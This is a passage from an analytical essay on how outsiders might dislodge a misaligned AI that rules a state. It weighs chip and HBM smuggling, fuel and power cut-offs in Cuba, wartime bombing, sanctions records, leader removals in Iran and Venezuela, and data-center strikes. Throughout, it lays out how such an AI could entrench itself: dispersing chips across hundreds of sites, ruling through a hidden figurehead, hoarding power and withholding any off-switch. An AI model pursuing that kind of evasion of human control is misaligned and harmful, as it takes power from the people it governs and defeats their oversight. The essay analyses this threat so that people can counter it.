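Public debate about an embargo gives its target time to stockpile. The United States announced its restrictions on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. Patel and colleagues calculate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of HBM to China in the roughly one month between those dates, more than half of the 13 million China collected in total. The whole stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips. Huawei also got more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC in Taiwan, in violation of export controls. Governments could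 give a captured state less warning by acting in secret, but secrecy is difficult when several parliaments and dozens of companies have to take part.

Smuggling continued after the rules took effect. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found in trade records that China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China.

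Nvidia denied for years that its chips were being smuggled. On December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating a Singapore-based customer, Megaspeed, over possible shipments to China. Nvidia later learned that Megaspeed did not want it to examine some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centers, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that Nvidia now has technology to help detect smuggling but that no company can stop it alone.

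Smugglers also move high-bandwidth memory (HBM) into China. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a report by The Information on one method. A small company designs processors too weak for data centers, and packaging firms attach Samsung or SK Hynix HBM to them. Under US rules, the processor determines whether such a package is restricted, so it can be shipped legally to Hong Kong. Couriers then carry it in luggage and car trunks to mainland China, where workshops melt the solder and remove the memory, cracking or warping many of the stacks. A broker in Shenzhen said the price of one unit had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. The account shows that this route exists, but it relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes.

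If most of the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents arrived in the three years after American controls began in October 2022, the flow was about 200,000 a year, enough to replace what a stock of 2 million loses annually at λ = 0.09. A small state with 100,000 chips would need less than a twentieth of that flow, but would have more trouble hiding it. Smugglers can hide servers in China's enormous electronics trade, while outsiders could search every ship that called at the ports of a small blockaded country. Much would depend on its land borders and their guards, who would be human on at least one side.

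### Models that anyone can copy

AI models are harder to block than chips because they are files, which don't have to be physically shipped across a border. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up the model, so anyone with enough chips can run it, and no company or government can recall the copies. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without their own leading AI keep such copies as insurance against a cut-off like the one in June 2026, and an autocracy can do the same.

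One of these models, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes four bits, the model fits in 1.4 terabytes, which a traveler could carry on a portable drive. Eighteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could hold it, and doing useful work with it would take a few more. Watching millions of people would take many copies and many more chips, but even North Korea could probably smuggle in enough chips to run a handful of copies.

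Such a model would be somewhat weaker than the best closed ones. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a July 2026 test by British and American government institutes, in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. The institutes had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. A captured state that ran on open models might therefore have trouble defending its networks against foreign AI, but it would still have a system that could sort police reports or recognize faces.

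Future open-weight models may be harder to get. In July 2026, the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and China could stop its own companies from publishing new ones. Neither government could take back the models that people have already downloaded.

Free copies of open models would also help anyone trying to remove the AI. If soldiers or engineers retook a data center, they might be afraid to switch off the system that scheduled food deliveries and balanced the grid. With an open model on a drive, they could start a replacement on the same chips. They would still need some assurance that the new model didn't share the old one's goals, and they would need people who could connect it to the trains and power stations before the food ran out.

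## What happened when closed states lost fuel and spare parts

A data center stops when it loses power, even if its chips still work, and fuel runs out much faster than processors wear out. Cutting off fuel and spare parts might therefore succeed where a chip embargo would be too slow. Several states have gone through something like this, and Cuba is going through it now.

### Cuba since January 2026

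In January 2026, after seizing Venezuela's president, the United States stopped Venezuelan oil from reaching Cuba and threatened tariffs on other countries that supplied the island with fuel. Over the next eight months, Cuba received one major shipment of Russian crude, about 100,000 tons, according to Xinhua's *Cuba suffers another nationwide blackout* (2026). The restrictions also keep out replacement parts for Cuba's power plants, according to ABC News' *Cuba hit with another blackout* (2026). US officials have said they want political and economic liberalization, possibly including the removal of President Miguel Díaz-Canel, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s ‘Maximum Pressure’ Campaign on Cuba, Explained*.

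News reports disagree about how often Cuba's national grid has collapsed this year, but the best-documented count is eight. Jimenez (2026), in *Eighth Nationwide Blackout in Cuba Blamed on Transmission Line Failures*, lists two collapses in March, three in July (on the 6th, 10th and 14th), two in August (on the 2nd and 3rd) and one on September 18. August 2 is a borderline case, since Jimenez writes that it affected five western provinces. The Spanish news agency EFE also counted eight, in ABC Color's *Más de la mitad de Cuba ya está conectada al sistema eléctrico* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations counted three in March, probably because it included a failure that left part of the island with power. A CBS News story reposted as Ya Libnan's *Cuba’s power grid collapses again* (2026) gives "at least" six, which is compatible with eight. On October 25, a line fault cut off only two eastern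 provinces, according to The Rio Times' *Cuba Grid Fails Again in 2 Eastern Provinces* (2026), and the national total was apparently still eight in early December.

Cubans also go without power when the grid is working, sometimes for more than 30 hours at a time. For the evening peak on September 11, the state utility expected to have 1,330 megawatts (MW) available against demand of 3,300 MW, according to *Cuba's Grid Collapse Is a Sovereign-Power Crisis Masquerading as a Fuel Shortage* (Diallo, 2026). By October 30, the forecast had fallen to 840 MW against demand of 2,800 MW, according to the state news site Cubadebate in *Unión Eléctrica pronostica para este viernes un déficit de 1990 MW* (2026).

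None of this has removed the government. *Trump's Cuban Revolution is stuck in limbo* (Averre, 2026) concluded that it was still "firmly in power" on November 2. In O'Connor's *Can Cuba Survive Two More Years of Trump?*, the Cuba specialist Theodore Henken says he thinks US officials were hoping the summer heat would set off an uprising. None came, which the historian Andres Pertierra attributes in the same article to "fear and despair." Pertierra also thinks the ruling party is probably weaker than at any time since 1959, so it might still fall, and ten months is a short time to judge by.

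Cuba has survived a longer one, though. After Soviet support ended, its economy shrank by about a third in the early 1990s, but the Communist Party stayed in charge. North Korea lost Soviet fuel in the same years, and a famine followed. Floods and the government's own policies also helped cause it. Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland, in *Famine in North Korea* (2007), estimate that 600,000 to one million people died. The Kim family kept control throughout.

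In Afghanistan, by contrast, shortages helped bring down the government. Mohammad Najibullah's regime survived for three years after Soviet troops left in 1989, but it depended on Soviet money, weapons and fuel, which stopped at the start of 1992. Its air force soon ran short of fuel. Within months, Abdul Rashid Dostum, whose militia had fought for the government, changed sides because he decided he would do better elsewhere, and Najibullah fell in April. An AI with a mostly automated police force would have fewer armed commanders who could defect.

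### How much of Cuba's power an AI would need

Suppose an AI ruled a country in Cuba's position and ran on 100,000 H100 chips, the fleet used as an example earlier. (Cuba has far fewer.) A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or nearly 1.3 kW per chip, including power for the processors, memory and fans. Cooling and electrical losses raise that to roughly 1.4 kW.

100,000 × 1.4 kW = 140 MW

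The table compares this with the utility's forecasts for the evening peak, the latest of which comes from Cubadebate's *La UNE pronostica una afectación de 1625 MW en horario pico* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Available | Demand | Share of the available power that 140 MW would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 11 | 1,330 MW | 3,300 MW | 11 percent |
| September 18 | 1,113 MW | 3,210 MW | 13 percent |
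| October 30 | 840 MW | 2,800 MW | 17 percent |
| December 4 | 1,255 MW | 2,850 MW | 11 percent |

Even a grid that cannot meet half of its country's demand could power a large AI fleet, though everyone else would have longer blackouts. An AI that could rule with 10,000 chips would need only 14 MW, which would hardly show up in national electricity statistics.

Fuel for the data centers would also be manageable. An oil-fired plant burns very roughly a quarter of a kilogram of fuel per kilowatt-hour, so generating 140 MW would take about 840 tons a day. At that rate, the single Russian cargo would have run the data centers for about four months, if the plants could burn all of it. Cuba also produces some heavy crude and gas, which a blockade can't stop.

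Solar power is even harder to cut off with an embargo. Cubadebate reports that Cuba's solar parks produced 4,418 megawatt-hours (MWh) on December 3. The data centers would use less than that, 3,360 MWh a day. But most solar power comes around midday, so running the data centers for the other 15 hours or so would take about 2,100 MWh of batteries, comparable to some of the largest battery plants in the world. A blockaded state would have had to buy those batteries before the blockade began.

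### Reserving power for the police

A utility that is short of power chooses whom to disconnect. Before the September collapse, the Cuban utility had already switched off 117 circuits in Havana, according to Jimenez. When the whole grid goes down, engineers restart it by building small local grids and later joining them together. On September 18, they set up local grids in three provinces, and some systems serving hospitals and emergency facilities were among the first to come back. A utility could prioritize a police headquarters or a data center in the same way. The White House already accuses the Cuban government of giving the ruling elite priority for supplies.

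A human ruler can let civilian shortages go only so far, because soldiers and police officers have power cuts at home too and hear their relatives complain about spoiled food. An AI that relied on people for coercion would have the same problem, but it could solve much of it by supplying a few thousand of their households.

The AI would have more trouble powering its surveillance network than its data centers. As a rough guess, the country might have a million cameras drawing 10 watts each and 5,000 mobile phone masts drawing 3 kW each. Together they would draw just 25 MW, much less than the data centers. But they are on nearly every circuit in the country, so the AI couldn't power them while leaving their neighborhoods dark unless it gave each one its own supply. Phone masts usually have batteries that last some hours, but Cuban outages last much longer and already interrupt telephone and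 Internet service. The AI might have plenty of computing power but very little information about what was happening in half the country's towns. Solar panels on the masts would help, but somebody would have to install thousands of them and stop people from stealing them.

### Why a steady supply may matter more than the total

The September collapse began with the failure of two power lines, not a fuel shortage. According to Jimenez, a line from Matanzas to Cienfuegos failed first, then one from Matanzas to Santa Clara. The grid then split into eastern and western halves, and both were down within minutes. The same two lines had failed together in August. A frequency fluctuation during the recovery brought the grid down again the next day, and the utility took 17 hours and 45 minutes to restore it.

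A data center that relied on this grid would have stopped in most or all of the eight collapses. Its own generators could have kept it running if enough fuel had been stored beforehand. Eighteen hours at 140 MW takes about 630 tons of fuel, so eight such outages would take around 5,000 tons, a twentieth of the Russian cargo. In May, Cuba's energy minister admitted that the country had no reserves of diesel or fuel oil for electricity. Diallo reports that 106 of the small generators spread across the island had shut down for lack of fuel.

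Repairs matter as much as fuel. The Antonio Guiteras plant, Cuba's largest, had at least 17 unplanned shutdowns in 2026 and has had no major overhaul since 2010. On October 30, it was one of five generating units that were broken down, and four more were under maintenance. On December 4, three units were broken down and four were under maintenance, and Guiteras was no longer among them. The power available at peak demand had risen by 415 MW in those five weeks, about three times what the hypothetical AI needs.

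An AI that could take any equipment in the country would probably disconnect some small power units from the public grid and keep spare units beside them. Suppose it needs two 70 MW units running at once, and each unit works 70 percent of the time. With only two units, both are running 49 percent of the time. With four, at least two are running 92 percent of the time, and with five, 97 percent. These figures hold only if the units fail independently, which they wouldn't if they all needed the same imported valve. The AI would also need mechanics who could keep each unit running 70 percent of the time without new parts, which would get harder every year.

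### Russian aircraft and machine tools

Cuba is poor and its plants were in bad shape before the blockade, so its breakdowns may exaggerate how much a cut-off would damage a stronger economy. Russia is a useful comparison. When it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its airlines depended on hundreds of Boeing and Airbus jets. Within weeks, both manufacturers stopped supplying parts and technical help.

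By August 2022, Aeroflot, Russia's largest airline, had begun taking planes apart for spares, including a nearly new Airbus A350, according to Reuters. The government had advised airlines to strip some aircraft for parts so that the rest could fly at least through 2025. Airlines also found other sellers. Reuters found in customs records that at least $1.2 billion of aircraft parts reached Russian airlines between May 2022 and June 2023, much of it through intermediaries in countries that had not joined the sanctions.

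Russian airlines kept operating but carried fewer passengers, about 128 million in 2019, 95 million in 2022 and 112 million in 2024. Closed foreign airspace caused some of the drop, so the figures overstate the effect of missing parts. The newest planes had the most trouble. In 2024, the newspaper Kommersant reported that about half of the 66 Airbus A320neo and A321neo jets in Russia were grounded because their engines needed specialized overhauls that no Russian workshop could do. Older jets are easier to keep flying because there are more worn-out ones to strip for parts and more mechanics who know them. The newest hardware an AI runs on would probably also be the hardest to keep working.

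Russia could still get machine tools, which cut the metal parts for everything from gearboxes to missiles, because China could make them. Chinese shipments of computer-controlled machine tools to Russia rose from $6.5 million in February 2022 to $68 million in July 2023, according to customs data reported by the *Financial Times*. The Kyiv School of Economics calculated that in the first ten months of 2023, Russia's imports of the goods most useful on the battlefield were only about 10 percent below their level before the sanctions. But economists at the Bank of Finland found that Chinese prices for export-controlled goods rose by 87 percent for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for other buyers.

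A state with oil to sell can keep a tank factory running even if its import bill nearly doubles. Russia's experience is therefore weak evidence about a cut-off in which every supplier takes part. China had commercial and strategic reasons to keep selling to Russia, but it might be less willing to sell to a neighbor that it believed a misaligned AI controlled.

### Ball bearings and synthetic fuel

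The Second World War is a harsher test because the attackers destroyed factories as well as stopping trade. American planners looked for industries that all the others depended on, and in 1943 they chose ball bearings, which went into almost every German vehicle, aircraft and machine. Germany made about half of its ball bearings around one town, Schweinfurt.

American bombers attacked the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt in August and October 1943. The first raid did great damage, cutting September output to 35 percent of its earlier level. The Americans lost about 60 bombers in the second raid, too many to repeat the attack soon, and did not return for four months. Germany used the pause to disperse production. Its engineers redesigned equipment to use fewer or different bearings, and its factories drew on their stocks. The machine tools had survived better than the buildings. After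 the war, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a large official study based on captured records and interviews, found no evidence that the raids had any measurable effect on essential war production.

Synthetic fuel turned out very differently. Germany had little oil and made much of its fuel from coal in a small number of huge plants. These plants were producing about 316,000 tons a month when the Allies began bombing them systematically in May 1944. Output fell to 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September. Their output of aviation gasoline dropped from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. According to the Survey, Germany used up nearly all its fuel stocks within six months, cut pilot training for lack of fuel, and began its last big offensive in the west that December without enough fuel to sustain it.

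How long a country can hold out against a shortage depends on three quantities:

T = S / (u − p)

Here S is the stock, measured in months of normal use, *u* is the country's current use as a share of normal use, and *p* is its current production and imports as a share of normal use. With Schweinfurt at 35 percent of its normal output and the other half of the industry unharmed, Germany would still have made 67.5 percent of its usual bearings. If it had held six months' stock (an invented figure), it could have kept using bearings at the normal rate for about 18 months. If it had also redesigned equipment to use 20 percent fewer bearings, the stock would have lasted four years. A fuel with the same stock and the same savings, but with production down to 5 percent, would run out in eight months.

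The comparison is somewhat unfair to the planners who chose bearings, because the Allies attacked the fuel plants far more persistently. Several thousand men had Leuna, the largest plant, partly running about ten days after the first raid. The bombers kept returning and the men kept repairing the plant through 22 attacks, and it averaged 9 percent of capacity from the first raid to the end of the war. During this campaign, Allied fighters could escort the bombers all the way, and the Soviet capture of Romania's oil fields in August 1944 removed Germany's main alternative source of fuel. If American bombers had been able to return to Schweinfurt every few weeks, Germany might have run seriously short of bearings too.

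The economist Mancur Olson thought that planners should judge a shortage by how much a country loses after everyone has adjusted to it, rather than search for indispensable goods. In *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963), he studied how Britain fed itself in three wars in which its enemies tried to cut off its food. Britain imported about four-fifths of its wheat before the First World War. During the war it plowed up pasture, milled more of each grain into flour, mixed in barley and potatoes, and gave food priority on ships. Germany, which grew most of its own food, went much hungrier. People need to eat, but they can replace one food with another, and a country can usually move land, labor and transport to whatever has become scarce.

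Chips in a captured state look more like bearings than fuel, because the old ones keep working when no new ones arrive. Electricity looks more like fuel, since a data center stores only a little and cannot run on anything else. The Survey thought that the German power grid had also been vulnerable, although the Allies never made it a main target. But an AI could make its most brutal cuts in fuel use. A state with a six-month stock and no new supplies runs out in a year if it halves its consumption. If the AI kept only the data centers and the police going, on a tenth of normal use, the same stock would last five years. Stored diesel deteriorates without treatment, so crude oil or coal would be easier to keep that long.

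Power stations also take longer to repair than a factory full of machine tools. In 2025, buyers of large transformers often waited two years or more for delivery, even in normal trade. A state under embargo could take transformers from towns it had decided to leave without power, as Aeroflot took parts from its own planes. To keep the data centers off, outsiders would have to attack the power stations again after each repair, as the Allies did at Leuna. The resulting fuel shortage still did not bring down the Nazi government, which lasted until Allied armies had occupied most of the country.

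### How often sanctions work

Most embargoes have involved no bombing, and there are enough of them to calculate a success rate. The best-known count is in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Ann Elliott and Barbara Oegg, third edition, 2007). It scores each case from 1 to 4 for how far the target did what those imposing the sanctions wanted, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. A case is a success if the product of the two scores is at least 9. By that standard, 70 of 204 cases succeeded, or 34 percent.

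| Goal of the sanctions | Successes | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 22 | 43 | 51 percent |
| Regime change or democratization | 25 | 80 | 31 percent |
| Ending a military adventure | 4 | 19 | 21 percent |
| Weakening the target's military | 9 | 29 | 31 percent |
| Other major policy change | 10 | 33 | 30 percent |

Regime change is the nearest equivalent to removing an AI from power, but the encouraging 31 percent figure may not carry over. A case can score 9 with only a partial result, if sanctions contributed substantially to it. In many of the regime-change cases, the senders also supported coups or rebels, or threatened force.

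Robert Pape, in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five, about 4 percent of all the cases. Of the other 35, he argued that force had decided 18, the target had never conceded in eight, six were trade disputes, and three were impossible to judge. Elliott answered that Pape's test was too strict, since governments commonly use sanctions together with force and nobody expects sanctions to succeed alone. Her question, whether sanctions help when combined with other measures, may be more useful for the captured state, because outsiders would surely combine an embargo with hacking and perhaps with bombing.

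Newer datasets are larger. The Global Sanctions Database, as Gabriel Felbermayr and colleagues first described it in 2020, shows success rising until about 1995 and falling since. The Threat and Imposition of Sanctions dataset has 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005, including threats that no government carried out. A target willing to give in has good reason to do so when threatened, so a list of imposed sanctions is left with the stubborn targets. A government trying to keep an AI in check by threatening its supplies might therefore do better than the record of imposed sanctions suggests, but a government trying to remove one would be starting with a target that had already refused.

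Sanctions work less often against autocracies than against democracies in Hufbauer and his co-authors' data, but their effect also depends on the type of autocracy. Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright studied authoritarian rulers between 1960 and 1997 in *Dealing with Tyranny* (2010). They found that sanctions made personalist dictators, who rule through personal loyalty, more likely to lose power. Sanctions had little effect on the leaders of military and single-party regimes, which raised more taxes at home and spent more on buying support and on repression. Cuba has so far fit the pattern of the military and single-party regimes.

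Personalist dictators are especially vulnerable to sanctions because they keep supporters loyal with money, much of it from abroad, and those supporters turn on them when the money runs out. An automated autocracy has fewer supporters to pay, which suggests that sanctions would be less effective against it, even if the AI rules through a single dictator.

### When the ruler feels no hardship

An embargo can hurt people until their rulers give in, or it can take away things the government needs to stay in control. Nearly all the cases in the statistics rely at least partly on hardship, which rulers have been good at passing on to others. Pape's example was Iraq, which lost almost half of its national output under the embargo of the 1990s while Saddam Hussein remained in office.

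An AI would not go hungry or have children to worry about, and a misaligned one might not care whether most people had enough to eat. But it would still need to feed the workers it depended on. If it relied on 100,000 technicians, miners and power workers, each with three dependents, those 400,000 people would need some 95,000 tons of grain a year, or about two shiploads. This assumes 0.65 kilograms per person per day, which provides about 2,200 calories. Governments usually exempt food from embargoes, and they would struggle to let in grain for millions of other people while keeping it from the AI's workers.

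That leaves the second way, and there the AI has a weakness that human regimes lack. The Cuban police can still patrol in a blackout because officers on foot or bicycle need no electricity. A state that relies on such officers becomes less effective gradually as supplies run down. A state that runs on data centers, cameras and drones might manage well on a fifteenth of its old power supply and then lose nearly everything when the last working transformer burns out. The AI could guard against this by keeping a human police force in reserve, but then it would again depend on people who could change sides.

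The same indifference to suffering makes the AI easier to bargain with in one respect. A dictator who gives in to foreign pressure may look weak to his generals and be killed for it, but an AI without generals could trade concessions, such as letting people emigrate, for supplies. The only concession it would have no reason to make is a working off-switch, unless it expected the alternative to be worse.

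## Whether removing the center brings down the state

Outsiders who can't wait for an embargo to work may try to remove whoever gives the orders. The United States removed Venezuela's leader in January 2026 and, with Israel, removed Iran's eight weeks later. Both governments stayed in power. They were run by humans, but they offer a recent test of the idea that a state with one ruler collapses when that ruler is removed.

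### Iran after Ali Khamenei

On February 28, 2026, a US-Israeli strike killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989. The defense minister, the army chief of staff and the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the political system, died the same day, according to The National's *Iran's 'mosaic defence'*. The attackers explicitly sought regime change, as Tocci (2026) noted two days later in *Decapitation Without Collapse*. An interim council took over immediately, and on March 8 Khamenei's son Mojtaba became supreme leader.

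The Guards kept firing missiles and drones throughout. *Mosaic Defence* (Mohan, 2026) traces this to a reorganization that began around 2007 and divided them into 31 provincial commands. Each has its own intelligence service, weapons and supplies, and may act on instructions Tehran gave in advance. The Jerusalem Post reports that every critical post had three to seven named replacements.

A plan of this kind had not been enough in June 2025, when Israel killed many senior commanders in the first two days of a 12-day war. Posts stood vacant, and Iran's missile attacks became less coordinated, though the loss of launchers may explain part of that. Carvalho and Rego (2026), in *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command*, argue that the 20-year-old doctrine took effect only in 2026. Iran had learned from the first war what was wrong, and it had time to prepare during the American military build-up.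 An attack on a state's leaders that doesn't bring down the state may therefore make the next attack harder.

Dispersal also had drawbacks. Mohan describes a decline from coordinated salvos to scattered launches, and reports of strikes on Turkish and Omani territory that the government apparently had not intended. The Soufan Center's *Iran's 'Mosaic Defense' Strategy* (2026) reports that the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, attributed the strikes on Oman to units that Tehran could not reach directly. Forces that can fight without orders are hard to call off. But their supply of missiles was limited, and Mohan suggests that the attackers would have gained more by concentrating on missile stores and factories than on commanders.

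The strike did change who holds power. In March, *Decapitation strikes unlikely to topple Iran's regime* (Vatanka, 2026) said that the Guards' growing power mattered more than the succession itself, and that US intelligence expected a weaker but more hardline regime. In July, *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) described a group of military, clerical and civilian figures making decisions together. Iran and the United States agreed in June to end the war, but *The War Inside Iran's Right* (Vatanka, 2026) reported that crowds in Tehran called the Iranian negotiators traitors. By the end of November, the US Navy was blockading Iran's ports, and Iran was refusing to reopen the Strait of Hormuz until Washington met seven conditions.

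Mojtaba Khamenei has not appeared in public since the February strike injured him. He avoids even audio recordings and communicates in writing or through deputies. Azizi (2026), in *Tehran Games*, thinks Khamenei is consolidating power, partly through Mohsen Rezaei, a former Guards commander whom he chose in August to run the national security council. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said on December 5 that the Guards were "calling the shots" and could remove Khamenei, but did not disclose the intelligence behind this view. Stephen (2026), in *‘They are calling the shots’*, points out that the same appointments could mean either that Khamenei is consolidating power or that the Guards are in charge.

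Iran's leader communicates only through written messages, and after nine months of close attention from the world's intelligence services, outsiders still disagree about whether he actually runs the country. An AI that ruled through a figurehead could use the same arrangement, which would hide its control well.

### Venezuela without Maduro

US forces seized President Nicolás Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, on January 3. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over. According to an article from the University of Wollongong, she appeared at her first cabinet meeting with the regime's two main strongmen beside her. She also chose a general to lead the presidential guard.

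Rodríguez then did much of what Washington wanted. By early March, she had toured oil fields with the US energy secretary, reached a mining agreement and restored diplomatic relations. Human rights groups had verified the release of at least 659 prisoners, but at least 759 people were still in prison for political reasons. The laws the government had used against its critics also remained in force. In *Two months without Maduro in Venezuela*, Dib (2026) regards the cooperation as a survival strategy under threat of force, not a change of conviction.

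The government's hold on power has changed little since. Rodríguez was supposed to serve for 90 days, but in late October she was still in office with no election scheduled (Garcia Cano, Cubillos and Coto, 2026, *Venezuela's opposition leader Machado returns after months in exile*). Four days after opposition leader Machado returned from exile, Rodríguez promised elections but set no date (MercoPress, 2026, *I am the right person*).

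Washington thus changed what the Venezuelan state did without dismantling it. The police and courts that had served Maduro kept working for his successor. This suggests that outsiders might find it easier to replace the leader of a centralized state than to make the whole state collapse. If engineers could replace a misaligned AI with a trustworthy system, the same cameras and drones would presumably obey the new system.

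An important difference is that a backup copy of an AI would have the same goals as the copy that outsiders had just destroyed. Rodríguez had her own freedom and career to protect, which gave her reasons to make a deal that Maduro had not made. The backup might be somewhat more willing to bargain than the destroyed copy, having learned that the outsiders carry out their threats, but it would have no separate interests for them to appeal to.

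Larger samples also suggest that regimes usually outlive their leaders. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime remained intact in 92 percent of cases. Most of the deaths were natural, which often leaves time to arrange a succession, so the figure probably overstates how well regimes survive a sudden attack.

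In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared assassination attempts that killed a leader with attempts that failed, reasoning that luck often decides the outcome. A move to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt. Removing one person can matter a good deal, but it would be an unreliable way to bring down the state.

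### Why Iraq and Libya are different

Iraq in 2003 is the usual example of a centralized state that collapsed when attackers struck its center. Mohan writes that its army fell apart within about 26 days because everything depended on Baghdad and Saddam Hussein, and that Iran's planners designed their provincial commands to avoid a similar collapse. Tocci contrasts Iran's many overlapping councils and security bodies with Saddam's Iraq and Gaddafi's Libya, which each centered on one man.

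The order of events makes this hard to confirm.

| State | Ground forces that took the capital | What happened to the leader | What happened to the regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | US troops, in April | US troops captured him in December | Collapsed in April |
| Libya, 2011 | Libyan rebels with NATO air support, in August | Rebels killed him in October | Collapsed in August |
| Venezuela, 2026 | None | US forces seized him in January | Survived under his deputy |
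| Iran, 2026 | None | An airstrike killed him in February | Survived under his son |

In Iraq and Libya, the regime fell months before anyone caught its leader, so neither case shows that removing a leader brings down a state. In both, an enemy army took the capital. Rigid central command may well have made Iraq's defeat faster, but four cases are too few to separate its effect from that of an invasion.

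Taking the capital did not give the winners control of the country, either. The American occupation authority dissolved Iraq's army in May 2003 and soon faced an insurgency. The Libyan rebels split into militias that later fought a civil war. Outsiders might likewise end an AI's rule over a country without leaving anyone able to govern it.

### One ruler, many replaceable parts

A state's authority is centralized if one person or system makes decisions that everyone else has to follow. Its machinery is centralized if a few places do work that no other place can take over. A state can have one kind of centralization without the other. Before the war, Iran had one supreme leader, but it also had 31 commands that could fight without him. A democracy can divide power among dozens of institutions that all rely on one port. So a state with one ruler doesn't necessarily have one place where an attack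 would stop it.

An AI could hold highly centralized authority while running on computers at many sites. All its decisions might come from the same model with the same goals, yet no single computer would have to be in charge. If outsiders killed the human figurehead, they would remove someone who had not been making the decisions. The targets worth attacking would be the large data centers, the power supply and the networks, and the effect of an attack would depend on how many of these the AI could lose and still govern.

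Dispersal might also cause fewer problems for an AI than it did for Iran. Iranian commanders who lost contact with Tehran had to guess what other commanders were doing, and some guessed badly. Copies of one model would tend to reach similar decisions from similar information, so an isolated copy could predict the others' decisions fairly well. But the copies would not all have the same information. An isolated copy would be unable to determine whether the war had ended, or whether an order came from another copy or from an enemy.

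If the people trying to free the country destroyed the data centers but not the armed drones that could act on earlier instructions, there might be nobody left who could tell the drones to stop.

### What needs a large data center

Training a leading AI model is the most physically concentrated work. Tens of thousands of chips have to exchange results continually, so they are usually in one building or in a few joined by very fast links. Researchers have been reducing the need for this constant communication. *DiLoCo* (Douillard and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, describes a method in which separate groups of chips work alone for a while before combining their results. In its tests, this cut communication by a factor of 500 with no loss of quality. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on computers spread over three continents. That model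 is far smaller than a leading one, but it shows that some training is possible over long distances.

Running a trained model takes far less hardware and electricity than training one. The open-weight model Kimi K3, for example, would fit on three servers with eight H100 chips each. Including cooling, they would draw about 34 kilowatts, which an ordinary commercial building could supply. Smaller models that recognize faces or license plates can run inside a camera or on one computer in a police station.

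| Task | What it needs | If the largest data centers stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Training a stronger successor | Tens of thousands of chips with fast links | It would stop or become much slower |
| Running thousands of copies for research or network defense | Many chips, which can be at several sites | Output would fall roughly with the number of chips lost |
| Running a few copies to plan and give orders | A few servers each | It could continue at any site that had a copy |
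| Recognizing faces and license plates | Small chips near the cameras | It could continue, but towns might not be able to combine their records |
| Directing police, trains and drones | Little computing but a working network | It could continue if the network did not run through those sites |

Losing its large sites would therefore damage an AI's prospects more than its control of the streets. An AI could prepare for this by spreading out its chips. If it needed 10,000 chips to rule and put 24 at each site, it would have about 417 sites. Hundreds of technicians would have to know where they were, and each site would need its own cooling, backup power and network connection. This would make the AI less vulnerable to bombing, but it would increase the risk that someone would inform on it or that a technician would shut off the power.

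Finding every site would be difficult. If outsiders have a 90 percent chance of finding each site, independently of the others, they have a 73 percent chance of finding all three data centers in the invented state. With 20 sites, the chance falls to 12 percent. On average, they would miss two of the 20. If the AI had divided 100,000 chips equally among the sites, those two would hold 10,000, which was enough to rule in the earlier example.

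In the first days of the Iran war, while Iran was attacking the Gulf states, drones directly struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged equipment at a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Amazon divides each region into zones so that if one fails, the others can take over. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the usual backup plans failed because two of the three zones in the Emirates went down together. The drones damaged buildings and power equipment, and the water used to fight the fires did further harm. Amazon expected a prolonged recovery.

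The third zone kept running, but some of its services had problems because they depended on the other two, according to a company statement in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. An AI that believed it had backups could likewise discover during an attack that they depended on the systems that had been hit. However, these were commercial sites in countries that had not expected to be at war, and an AI that had seen what happened to them would have good reason to test its backups and protect its buildings.

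### Sabotage as a deterrent

The best-known argument that data centers are exposed in this way is about preventing a takeover, not reversing one. It appears in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a country about to build AI far beyond human ability would threaten every rival, because it might use the AI to dominate them or might lose control of the AI. They expect rivals to act before either happens. Rivals could spy on the project, secretly spoil its training runs by cyberattack and, if that failed, attack its power stations or data centers.

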